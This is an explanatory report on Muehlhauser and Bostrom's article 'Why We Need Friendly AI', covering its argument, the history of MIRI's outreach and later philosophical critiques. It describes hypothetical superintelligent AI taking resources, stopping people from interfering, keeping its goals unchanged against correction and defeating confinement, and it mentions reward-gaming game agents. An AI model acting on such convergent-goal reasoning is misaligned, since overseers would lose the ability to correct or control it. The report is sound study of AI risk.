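# Muehlhauser and Bostrom's "Why We Need Friendly AI"

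## The article, its authors and its purpose

In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom argue that machines will probably replace humans in steering the future, and that this could happen suddenly. By default, those machines would not share human values, and people could lose everything they care about. Muehlhauser and Bostrom conclude that research on giving such machines suitable goals should begin now, well before anyone knows how to build them.

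Both authors ran small research institutes. Muehlhauser was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and wrote in its *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) that he had been in charge for just over a year. Bostrom, a philosopher, had founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005 and was its director.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom wrote "Why We Need Friendly AI" for *Think*, a journal that the Royal Institute of Philosophy launched in 2002 as a popular counterpart to its academic journal, *Philosophy*. On its website, the Royal Institute recommends *Think* to general readers, schools and A-level students, most of whom are between sixteen and eighteen. The article is on pages 41 to 47 of issue 36 (volume 13, spring 2014). It was online by 18 December 2013, when Muehlhauser's institute, MIRI, announced it and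 put a copy on its website with the publisher's permission. The article has four endnotes and no mathematics. Muehlhauser and Bostrom answer only a few objections and refer readers to the philosopher David Chalmers for replies to many more.

Near the end, Muehlhauser and Bostrom name MIRI and FHI, their own institutes, as the two "currently working most directly on this difficult problem". A note at the foot of the article discloses both men's posts, and in 2013 there were few other places to name. Still, when they write that outreach can attract money and people to the problem, they are also recommending their employers. Neither institute had many people working on it. MIRI ended 2013 with five full-time staff, one of them a researcher. According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), FHI had hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey,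 in 2011 and 2012.

### Terms

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. Muehlhauser and Bostrom's examples include scientific discovery, manufacturing, social aptitude and strategic action. The definition doesn't require consciousness, since a machine with no inner experience could still outperform people.

The results an agent gets depend on its goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final goal. If someone saves money to travel, travel can be treated as the final goal and saving as the instrumental one. If the trip is cancelled, they no longer have that reason to save. Some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, and writers on AI call these "convergent". Acquiring resources is the standard example. The article describes a machine whose final goal is to solve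 the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem about prime numbers. The machine doesn't value land or electricity for their own sake, but it can calculate more if it has more of both.

A utility function is a rule that scores possible outcomes and so fixes what an agent prefers. In the textbook version, the agent considers each action *a* open to it, multiplies the score U of every possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the products:

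EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The machine then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the rule scores a world by how many decimals of pi the machine has calculated, which is another of the article's examples of an arbitrary goal. An action with a 10% chance of producing a trillion decimals, and otherwise none, scores 100 billion, so the machine chooses it over an action that is certain to produce a billion. Whether anyone survives doesn't affect the total, because nobody included it in the rule.

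A utility function records preferences, and it can give a high score to kept promises or paperclips as easily as to happiness. Utilitarianism is a theory of what is right, roughly that one should maximise total well-being. The word "utility" leads some people to confuse the two. On Fermat's Library, a website where readers annotate papers, one reader of Muehlhauser and Bostrom objected that a utility function suits only a utilitarian view of the world.

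The term "Friendly AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who from 2000 to 2004 was the only person at what is now MIRI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) used it for the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He meant both systems that have just reached that point and systems far beyond it. He therefore ruled out any method that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a method might work for a while but would fail later.

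Yudkowsky's glossary gives "Friendly AI" three senses. It can mean the field of study, an AI designed to be Friendly, or an AI that is currently Friendly. An AI can fit the second sense without the third, since a design can fail. Yudkowsky also wrote that he chose the term to avoid implying any particular internal solution, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. Muehlhauser and Bostrom use the term more specifically, for an AI with human, "or at least humane", values encoded in its utility function. Their definition therefore requires an agent that has a utility function, as well as good behaviour. In this report, a Friendly AI is a highly capable AI whose goals are humane, so that it benefits people and does not harm them.

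The Riemann example also appears in the 2001 text, but Yudkowsky gave it less weight there. He imagined a sceptic objecting that an AI told to solve the problem might turn the solar system into computing hardware and exterminate humanity in the process. He classed this as a "Devil's Contract" scenario, in which a machine follows the letter of an order but not its spirit, and he thought people raised such scenarios far more often than their likelihood and severity justified. Muehlhauser and Bostrom present the same catastrophe as the default outcome, which could happen even without a misread order.

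Much of this work is now called alignment, and MIRI later wrote of "aligned" systems in its technical agenda. One commenter on a forum post about that agenda, *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, recalled finding the words "friendly" and "unfriendly" silly and anthropomorphic, which had made the scenarios seem implausible. This was only one reader, but Yudkowsky had tried to prevent the same misreading in 2001.

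### MIRI's retreat from outreach

Muehlhauser and Bostrom end by listing three kinds of work that people could already do: strategic research, technical research and raising awareness. The article is an example of the third, and it appeared just as MIRI was giving up awareness-raising.

Until early 2013 MIRI was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the Friendly AI part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, it put most of its effort from 2006 onwards into outreach, including an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Singularity University took over the Summit in December 2012. MIRI (2013) then announced, after three months of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders, that it would do less public outreach and move its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI.

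MIRI gave two reasons for the first change. More outreach might not add much to what it had already done, and FHI and a new centre at Cambridge were taking on outreach with a university prestige that MIRI could not match. Its case for mathematics was partly that other researchers would be more likely to engage with it. Arguments about the long-term strategy of AI rest on assumptions that other researchers may not share. MIRI listed among these the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and the article depends on it. A mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without accepting any of these assumptions. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft of one result within hours of MIRI posting it.

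Muehlhauser gave his own reasons for doing technical work in an October 2013 discussion with three critics of MIRI's plans, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. He said that no one else was going to make the technical progress, and he expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to build the systems, not from philosophical reflection. He also said that technical problems attracted stronger thinkers, whom he then wanted to work on strategy as well. Yudkowsky said more bluntly that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem on its own, so the mission was to "just go do it". That position fits a little awkwardly with the article's appeal to the readers of *Think*.

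The article also fits poorly with the April plan. MIRI had resolved to invest little in 2013 in what it called expository research, which is writing that sets out existing ideas clearly. The newest works in the article's endnotes date from 2012, so Muehlhauser and Bostrom may have drafted it before that decision.

In the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser distinguished direct outreach, which tells people about the problem of controlling a superintelligence, from indirect outreach, which first teaches them related ideas such as how to reason well. Direct outreach in 2013 included six general-audience talks. He put the audiences, from memory, at 15 at the software company Heroku, 20 at Facebook, 30 at Oxford, 40 each at Stanford and the start-up Quixey, and 50 at the Effective Altruism Summit, a meeting of people who try to use evidence to do the most good. The summit talk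 led to some donations. He had no specific evidence that the other five had any benefit beyond keeping in touch with existing supporters. He had not strongly expected such evidence so soon, but he still counted its absence against the talks. Networking events had produced "negligible value" as far as he could tell, because newcomers were too unfamiliar with the ideas. MIRI also had a small website, Friendly-AI.com, which drew about 50 visitors a month.

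Indirect ways of attracting supporters looked more effective. Yudkowsky was writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction about clear thinking, and MIRI gave away more than 2,500 paperback copies of its opening chapters. Whenever someone first did something useful for MIRI, such as donating or doing research, Muehlhauser asked how they had found it. The most common answer was now the novel, followed by Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. Muehlhauser's explanation was that early appeals about superintelligence had drawn people interested in future technology, who responded to basic arguments more or less by free association, while the novel and essays drew people who wanted to reason better.

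This evidence is thin because a tally of first contacts leaves out everyone who read the novel and did nothing, and it favours the most widely read works. Muehlhauser warned that data then being gathered could overturn his conclusions. But the finding went against much of what his institute had done for years, so it is hard to attribute to wishful thinking.

He did not mention the *Think* article among these efforts. He listed it in the companion part of the review, on MIRI's strategic and expository research, as one of four papers aimed at journals, and gave no figures for it. The web statistics there cover blog posts and interviews (the most popular, on when AI will arrive, had about 15,500 page views) but not downloads of papers. He added that MIRI did not yet have a quantitative way to measure what its expository work achieved. MIRI had earlier said that its expository papers were useful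 chiefly because thousands of people read them on its website and staff sent them to dozens of interested contacts a month, and that few people came across them in journals. The article may have been useful in the same way. There is no record of anyone changing their mind, giving money or taking up research because of it.

By mid-2014 the change of course was complete. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) left most public outreach to FHI, the Cambridge centre, the new Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. MIRI had heard that AI researchers were starting to accept that the problem looked important and to ask what their students could do about it. It credited the university groups and Russell's conversations at conferences with this change.

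### The book and the article's reach

Bostrom developed these ideas at greater length in his book *Superintelligence*, which came out in the summer of 2014. Sandberg, a long-time member of FHI, recalls that Bostrom started a book on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of losing humanity's long-term potential) in 2009, and that the chapter on AI outgrew it and became a separate book. Participants at an FHI conference had an early manuscript in January 2011, nearly three years before the article appeared. MIRI staff spent over 100 hours commenting on drafts during 2013, and by that October Muehlhauser was starting a reading group on a nearly complete draft.

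The article is a short public version of a case that Bostrom had already worked out at length in a book, though neither its text nor its endnotes mention the book. In an interview, *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said he had wanted the book to get the risk taken seriously and to break the problem of control into smaller pieces that academics could work on. The article takes up the first aim, but its only work on the second is a list of questions about a page long.

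The book reached a very large audience. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reported that supporters compared it to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book on pesticides, that the philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit praised it, and that Elon Musk posted a warning on Twitter. The philosophy podcast The Partially Examined Life (2015) had Bostrom and Muehlhauser on as guests that January to discuss the book.

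Pavel Mokin translated the article into Russian as *Почему нам нужен дружественный ИИ*, and Bostrom keeps the translation on his website. In December 2025, Crossref, a registry in which publishers record citations, had 20 entries for works citing the article, two of them parts of the same book on rights for robots. The count is probably low, since Crossref includes only what publishers deposit. Several of the works concern the risks of advanced AI or existential catastrophe. Others are on more distant subjects: a paper on networks of implanted medical devices, three on anxiety about technology, and an essay on Herder's theory of the origin of language. Judging by their titles, only two set out to argue against Friendly AI, and only one of those, a reply from 2020, names Muehlhauser and Bostrom.

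## The argument step by step

Muehlhauser and Bostrom do not number their premises. Put in order, and in something close to their own terms, the case runs like this:

1. Human intelligence is an accident of evolution, far below the highest level that physics allows.
2. People will probably build machines that far surpass them at reasoning and at developing technology. The machines need not be conscious to steer the future better than humans can.
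3. Those machines may not share human values.
4. Control could pass to them suddenly, because of a computing overhang, recursive self-improvement or both.
5. A superintelligent machine with almost any final goal would have a reason to take the resources people depend on, and to stop people from interfering. People would be in no position to bargain with it.
6. But people will build these machines, so they may be able to choose humane goals for them. Success would avert the catastrophe and put a superintelligence to work for good.

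"Why We Need Friendly AI" concludes that researchers should start on the problem now. Under its argument, a machine with the wrong goal is dangerous even if it works exactly as built, doesn't hate people and never becomes conscious.

### Machines that outdo people

Muehlhauser and Bostrom compare human intelligence to a small base camp on a vast mountainside. Computers already beat people at arithmetic and chess, and the authors say there is reason to expect similar gains in general reasoning, but they don't give the reason. They quote the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who expected thinking machines to soon surpass people and eventually take control. Turing's opinion carries weight, but it is only an opinion. The first premise and most of the second are assertions, which Muehlhauser and Bostrom expect many scientifically minded readers to accept already.

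Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue in one sentence that consciousness is irrelevant. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, used the term "machine superoptimizer" instead of "superintelligence" to leave out such human qualities, because people tend to associate intelligence with good qualities such as carefulness and honesty. They meant only a machine that is very good at achieving its goals, whatever those are, in many kinds of environment.

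### Two ways the change could be sudden

A computing overhang can build up if hardware keeps getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence proves very hard to write. By the time someone writes that software, there will be cheap hardware everywhere to run it on.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a certain sum of money buys just enough hardware today to run one human-level AI, but nobody has the software. If the price of computing halves every two years and the software arrives after 20 years, the price will have halved ten times, to 1/1,024 of its starting level. The same sum then buys enough hardware to run 1,024 copies as soon as the program works. If the software had been ready at the start, the sum would have bought enough hardware for one copy at first, two after two years and four after four, and people would have had two decades to adjust.

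The owner might prefer a faster program to more copies. If the program could use all that hardware to think 1,024 times faster, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, though not every program speeds up this way. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If prices halved every four years, the same sum would buy enough hardware to run only 32 copies.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom write that AIs could quickly outnumber people and might run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds. They give no figures. If each sum of money buys 1,024 copies, outnumbering humanity would take about eight million such sums, so the claim holds only with a longer delay, a lower starting price or enormous spending. They offer the overhang as a supposition, and their inference from it is sound. If hardware runs far ahead of software, the first working program could spread very fast.

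An AI can become more capable through recursive self-improvement even without spare hardware. Greater capability would help it achieve almost any final goal, so it has an instrumental reason to improve itself. It can't improve itself much while human engineers are better at designing AI, but once it matches them, it can do their work on its own design. Each new version is a better designer than the last, so it can find improvements that its predecessor missed.

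How far self-improvement goes depends on how much each round adds. In another invented example, a machine starts with the same design skill as its human designers, scored at 100. If every round makes the machine 10% better, its score passes 11,000 after 50 rounds. If the first round adds 10 points and each later round adds half as much as the one before, its score never reaches 120. Muehlhauser and Bostrom assume something like the faster case when they write that the process would leave the human level behind "quickly". They offer no evidence about how much each round would add, so their argument supports the claim that the change could be sudden but doesn't show that it would be.

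### Why a goal in mathematics could be fatal

The argument for danger rests mainly on the fifth premise. The reasoning behind that premise is in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), a longer paper that defends two theses about goals. Bostrom thanked Muehlhauser, among others, for comments on it. None of the four endnotes in the *Think* article cites the paper, although one sentence about intelligence and goals is copied from it almost word for word.

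The first thesis is orthogonality. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he argues that a machine could be highly intelligent even if its only goal were to count the grains of sand on a particular island. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wants to be unintelligent might not remain intelligent.

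The orthogonality thesis draws some support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. On that view, a machine could know every moral truth and have no desire to act on it. Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, since a machine might plan very well while lacking whatever faculty lets people grasp moral truths. These arguments concern which minds are possible and leave open which ones engineers are likely to build.

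The second thesis is that some instrumental goals are convergent. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. The article mentions three of these (self-preservation, acquiring resources and self-improvement) and says that "we can predict" advanced AIs will have them.

Bostrom was more guarded in 2012. An agent with good advisers may have little need for intelligence of its own, and intelligence has drawbacks. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. Agents that can't yet gather resources easily may not find it worthwhile, and powerful rivals complicate the analysis in ways that he said nobody fully understood. His case is strongest for a superintelligence with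 no serious rivals. A sudden change of control would make such a machine more likely, so the fourth premise helps support the fifth.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom illustrate this with their Riemann machine, whose goal sounds harmless. People also need the land and electricity that would help it calculate, and they would object to losing them. A clever machine would foresee this and treat people as an obstacle. The article quotes Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither loves nor hates you, "but you are made of atoms it can use for something else".

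A sceptic might object that a machine working on a mathematical problem could stop once it had a proof. Bostrom's 2012 paper addresses this in a footnote about a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could count them again to be more certain. Each check is worth less than the last, but if checking has no downside for the machine and no other action scores higher, it keeps checking and keeps acquiring resources to check with. A machine could keep checking a proof in the same way. A designer might be able to prevent this by making sure that checking does have a downside.

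The article suggests in a parenthesis that someone might build a machine with such a goal because arbitrary goals could be easier to specify than what humans value. This matters because orthogonality shows only that a machine could have bad goals. To expect bad goals by default, we also need a reason to think that good ones are hard to supply.

Muehlhauser and Helm had made that case at length. They imagine a genie that will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral principles it is given, literally and throughout the universe. If the principle is to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat one blissful experience for ever. A machine told to minimise human suffering could painlessly kill everyone, and one told to satisfy people's desires might do so most easily by rewiring people to want only to lie on the ground.

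Muehlhauser and Helm add evidence from psychology. In one experiment, men pointed to the more attractive of two photographed faces and then had to explain their choice. Sometimes the experimenters had secretly swapped the photographs. Few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Muehlhauser and Helm infer that people know their own values too poorly to write them down. According to an analysis of their paper published by the IEET, a think tank on ethics and technology, the psychology may not add much. The analysis also raised the question of whose values "our" values were meant to be, since many people's goals are violent or conflict with other people's. The *Think* article doesn't answer that question either.

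### Confinement and better morals

Muehlhauser and Bostrom answer three objections. The first is that people could keep a dangerous AI confined, for instance by denying it access to the internet. They reply that this would pit human intelligence against superhuman intelligence, and that nobody should be confident that the humans would win. Also, if one team has built such a machine, others are probably close behind and may be less careful, especially if governments are racing each other. Confinement might therefore only delay the danger. They still recommend it as an extra precaution during development.

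The point about other teams is the stronger half of the reply, since it would hold even if confinement worked perfectly. But it is also a problem for Friendly AI, because one team's success in building a humane machine doesn't prevent a less careful team from building one that isn't.

The second objection is that more intelligent machines will be more moral than people, who should therefore accept their judgement. Muehlhauser and Helm found a version of it in the work of the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, who noted that people with higher IQs tend to commit fewer crimes. They answered that human IQ has little to do with machine intelligence. The *Think* article makes the same reply by appealing to orthogonality, the idea that a machine can search for effective plans in the service of any goal, and calls the expectation that it will be moral "sheer anthropomorphism". Muehlhauser and Bostrom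 add that plenty of clever people are immoral. Hall could accept this, since he was only describing a tendency. Their reply therefore depends on orthogonality, which other philosophers have attacked.

### Letting the successors' values win

A related view is that humans have no right to insist on their own values. Muehlhauser and Bostrom attribute it to the economist Robin Hanson and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and give each only a few lines.

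Hanson set out his position in a reply to another paper, by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. A forum post reproduces the reply as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*. Hanson argues that humanity's powers have grown at an increasing rate over the long run, and that values have changed faster whenever powers grew faster. He concludes that people live to see more powerful descendants whose values they dislike, and that it matters little whether those descendants are machines or biological.

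He used the term "value totalitarians" for people who would hold back progress until they were sure they could control their descendants' values. He also saw that rival teams posed a difficulty, because either every team would have to adopt good values, or the first to succeed would have to adopt them and then stop all the others. The second option would take a concentration of power that he distrusted. He still thought the approach should be one of the options. He himself preferred legal contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to keep certain loyalties, according to a summary by David Chalmers that Hanson quotes in *When Is “Soon”?*.

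Contracts only work between parties that have something to offer each other. Muehlhauser and Bostrom compare people facing a superintelligence to chimpanzees facing people, and if that is right, humans would have nothing to offer. The person who reposted Hanson's comment objected instead that someone has to choose the design of the first machines, and that making them indifferent to people imposes values on them just as much as making them friendly does.

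"Why We Need Friendly AI" summarizes only part of Moravec's view, in which robotic corporations overrun humanity and we console ourselves that they are our "mind children". In his 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*, companies without human staff support everyone through taxes. Built-in laws make the companies behave honestly and act together against any that go rogue. The laws stop working in space, where a research division whose parent firm has failed can redesign itself with no voters or customers to restrain it. In Platt's 1995 *Wired* article *Superhumanism*, Moravec said that such machines would eventually want to use the Earth and that humanity would probably not last long afterwards.

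Moravec didn't regard this as extinction. He said the robots would be "a continuation of us", as children are of their parents. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) wrote that the machines would share our goals and values. His prospect is attractive because of those shared goals and values, but if orthogonality is true, nobody can count on machines having them without working for it. Moravec partly agreed, telling Platt that crafting these machines and the laws that control them would be the most important thing humanity ever does.

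Muehlhauser and Bostrom first remark that children who kill and eat their parents are not everyone's idea of a happy family. They then argue more seriously that even people willing to sacrifice themselves for worthier successors would have to make sure the successors were worthier. Otherwise they might die for a mass of computers working on the Riemann hypothesis. This answers the charge of selfishness well, because even someone who gives humans no special standing would still have to choose the successors' goals.

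### The ancient Greeks and extrapolated values

Muehlhauser and Bostrom see one good reason not to give machines all our current values. They ask what would have happened if the ancient Greeks had faced the transition to machine control and had programmed their own values as the final goal. Most people now believe there has been moral progress since then, such as the prohibition of slavery, which the Greeks' machines would have prevented. We are presumably far from perfect too, so fixing our own values forever would repeat the mistake.

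The example relies on a point from Bostrom's 2012 paper that the article leaves out. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to resist changes to them. Greeks who changed their minds about slavery might have been unable to change the machines' goals.

The article then describes one proposed solution, which is to give machines a procedure for working out extrapolated values, meaning what people would value if they knew more, were wiser and were more the people they wished to be. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, explains the idea with an example. A friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, so you bring lemonade because you think your friend would want it if they knew what you know. The page also considers what people would want if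 they had heard more arguments or understood themselves better. For example, a person bent on revenge might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a society.

Clever Greeks could have used this approach without foreseeing any particular reform. They would only have needed to notice that people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and to define the machine's goal accordingly. They could not simply have told it to do what is right, since a machine needs a question whose answer it can compute.

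Arbital traces the idea to John Rawls and Nelson Goodman, who described how people adjust their principles and particular judgements until the two fit, and to ethical theories on which a person's good is what an ideally informed adviser would recommend. Muehlhauser and Helm thought that extrapolation might remove contradictions from people's values and leave room for moral progress. They also said nobody knew which procedure to use, whose values to feed into it, whether different people's values would converge, or whether a machine could run the process without doing unacceptable harm. "Why We Need Friendly AI" calls extrapolation only a possible solution.

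### Starting now

The third objection is that the change to machine control is too far off to work on. Muehlhauser and Bostrom reply that economic incentives favour speed over safety, and that curiosity can too. They quote J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, on scientists' habit of building whatever is "technically sweet" and arguing about it afterwards.

This is a good reason to expect too little safety work if everyone waits, but it doesn't show that early work would be useful. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson made the contrary case that spending resources early needs a compelling reason, because people will know more about the problem later and resources spent now won't be available then.

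The possibility of a sudden transition could be a reason to start research now. If control might pass to machines within months, people could run out of time soon after they learned what they needed to know. The article never spells out this argument, and it gives no dates or probabilities to help readers judge it. Hanson complained in *When Is "Soon"?* that Chalmers, too, relied on a very fast takeoff when pressed.

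Muehlhauser and Bostrom do ask what anyone can usefully do while so little is known about future AI. They propose three kinds of work:

- **Strategic research** would ask which technologies raise or lower the risk and how to shift funding towards the safer ones. It would also look for ways to avoid an arms race, compare AI with dangers such as nuclear weapons and asteroids, and try to forecast when AI will arrive.
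- **Technical research** would look for safe methods of confinement and for an AI that answers questions without having a superintelligence's dangerous abilities. It would also study how to derive a consistent utility function from inconsistent human behaviour, and how a machine can keep its goals when its picture of the world changes.
- **Raising awareness** would mean outreach to researchers, philanthropists and the public.

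The last two technical questions are the least familiar. Arbital gives a simple example of a changing picture of the world, in which a machine that values heat discovers that heat is not a basic substance. Its designers would want it to keep valuing the same thing, which physics now describes as the disordered motion of particles, and they would need to know how to ensure this.

People choose differently when the same options are worded differently, so no single utility function fits all their choices. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a method from 2004 that treats these inconsistencies as random errors around a person's true preferences. They suggest that the inconsistencies may instead arise because the brain has several systems for valuing things, a deliberate one that plans and older ones that repeat whatever worked before. If the deliberate system is more consistent, researchers might be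 able to infer a utility function from that system alone.

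## Critics of the danger and of the remedy

Muehlhauser and Bostrom answered three objections, and philosophers have since raised harder ones. Some critics say nobody has shown that the danger is real. Others accept the danger but reject Friendly AI as the remedy because they think it will fail, would serve the wrong beings, or would leave people unfree even if it worked.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

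Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the case for worry to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (orthogonality). They take these premises mainly from Bostrom's 2012 paper and his book and do not cite the *Think* article. They think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but that "intelligence" has to change its meaning between the two, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The same fault would let someone conclude that a river has two lenders because it has two banks and banks lend money.

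In the claim about superintelligence, "intelligence" means general intelligence, or more of whatever people have. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given goal. But people can also think about their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that as a poor use of a life and stop. A machine that greatly exceeded people in nearly every domain should be able to do the same, so orthogonality is not obviously true of general intelligence.

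Using the instrumental sense in both premises creates another problem, because a machine can be intelligent in that sense without being dangerous. The program AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than people do but poses no threat, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that could do the general's job would stop short of questioning its own goal. They find it arbitrary that writers on AI risk expect a much-improved AlphaGo to realise that killing everyone would raise its chances of winning, but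 not that some things matter more than winning at Go.

The objection fits the *Think* article well. Muehlhauser and Bostrom say a superintelligence would surpass people in social aptitude and strategy, but when they deny that it would be moral, they mention only its search for "instrumentally optimal plans". They don't explain why a machine better than people at almost everything else would be no better at judging its own aims.

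The mathematician Olle Häggström posted a reply within months. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would nearly always keep that goal because it has no other standard for judging alternatives. A machine that wants paperclips would decide whether to care about ecosystems instead by asking which choice would lead to more paperclips. It would change its goal if, for example, a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did and offered 10^17 paperclips in return, because changing would then lead to more paperclips.

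Häggström also answers the charge of arbitrariness, arguing that a superintelligence could consider any thought that a person can but would accept only the true ones. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. For a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing everyone did not reduce its wins, doing so would have zero utility, and the machine would be right to reject the claim that the utility was negative.

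Häggström knows that this reply works only if such words have no meaning beyond the agent's own goal. It fails if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, but he admits that his own assumption of a stable final goal is slightly circular. He concludes from the argument itself only that the risk is above zero, which is much weaker than the article's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

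Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) makes the Tall Order look even harder to meet. In a 2020 survey that he cites, 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% favoured internalism, the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without having some reason or motive to do it. Dung grants a strong form of internalism but argues that it gives no protection, because it concerns only what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine wrote excellent papers on ethics, said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

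Still, people do change their deepest aims, and they are the best available example of general intelligence. Dung suggests that human final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which reflection does not change, but hunger strikers make that doubtful. He also suggests that machines may differ from people. Whether they do depends on how engineers build them. According to AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, today's leading systems behave more like humans than the early writers expected, partly because companies train them on human text. Such a system may not have one fixed goal by which it judges all others.

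Müller and Cannon have therefore found that the article depends on the unstated assumption that a machine will judge any new goal by its old one. They haven't shown that the assumption is false. They also concede that a purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage and that their argument may contain a mistake.

### "Ought" and "is"

Boyles and Joaquin (2020), in *Why friendly AIs won't be that friendly*, respond to the article by name and offer "a more natural but bleaker outlook", in which superintelligent AIs, if they arise, will not be very friendly. The three-page note appeared in "Curmudgeon Corner", a column for short opinion pieces in the journal *AI & Society*. The publisher's free abstract gives the conclusion without the argument. Chan (2020) writes in *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity* that, in their view, people can only hope for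 the best.

One of the note's four references is a chapter on David Hume's principle that no "ought" follows from facts alone, so the principle probably plays some part in the argument. Boyles has since applied it to machines at length in *Can't Bottom-up Artificial Moral Agents Make Moral Judgements?* (2024), but that paper states his later view and may differ from what he and Joaquin argued in 2020.

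The later paper concerns machines that learn morality from experience, much as children do. Boyles points out that the data such a machine gathers about its surroundings are all facts. He argues that no "ought" follows from these facts, so the machine's moral judgements have no proper basis. If it picks up the customs of the people around it, it has learned what they do, not what they should do. It would also have no grounds for choosing utilitarianism over Confucian ethics. He had already extended the argument to machines programmed with ethical principles. One component of such a machine models the world and another ranks possible outcomes, and he sees no way to combine them without inferring an "ought" from facts.

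The following reply to Boyles is original to this report. Hume's principle applies to arguments in which every premise is a fact. "This child is in pain" doesn't by itself imply that anyone should act. If we add that people ought to relieve pain when they can, a duty does follow. Designers supply the equivalent of that second premise when they write a utility function, so the machine never has to derive the scores it gives outcomes from its predictions about the world. A chess program prefers a winning position to a losing one in the same way.

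Boyles partly accepts this. He grants that ordinary computer programs contain prescriptions, but objects that these have no ethical worth. He may be right, but Friendly AI is meant to protect people, and a machine could do that very well without being able to give a philosophical justification for it.

Machines that learn their goals also need a standard, and engineers provide it by choosing what to reward. Dung observes that engineers can train a system to pursue more or less any reward, including a foolish one. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles forever collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. This is a real reason to fear that friendliness will fail, but the cause is a badly chosen reward, and it is logically possible to choose a better one.

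Extrapolated values raise a slightly different question, because they depend on what people *would* want in other circumstances. Boyles and Joaquin may have had this in mind, since a library record lists counterfactuals among their note's keywords. Whether a friend would want lemonade if she knew the orange juice had run out is a question about her psychology. A machine could answer it correctly without judging that she ought to have lemonade, so it would not have to derive an "ought" from an "is" here either.

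But people would have to make some value judgements that no amount of data could settle. They would have to decide that the machine should act on the answer, and whose wishes it should consult. They would also have to define "wiser", since one person may think it wise to accept an injustice that another thinks it wise to fight. Hume's principle shows that a machine can't get its values from data alone, but it doesn't rule out people giving it values.

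Chan suggests another way friendliness could fail. An AI that could replace managers and political leaders might need to be able to consider other aims, one of which might be hostile. This reverses Müller and Cannon's point, since a machine clever enough to reason its way out of a bad goal might also abandon a good one. Häggström's published argument about paperclips, though written for a different purpose, suggests a reply. A machine that wanted people to flourish would have a reason to keep that goal, because it would expect them to flourish less if it didn't. Anyone who expects reflection to correct bad goals but leave good ones unchanged probably has to assume that there are moral truths for the machine to find.

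### Animals and species yet to evolve

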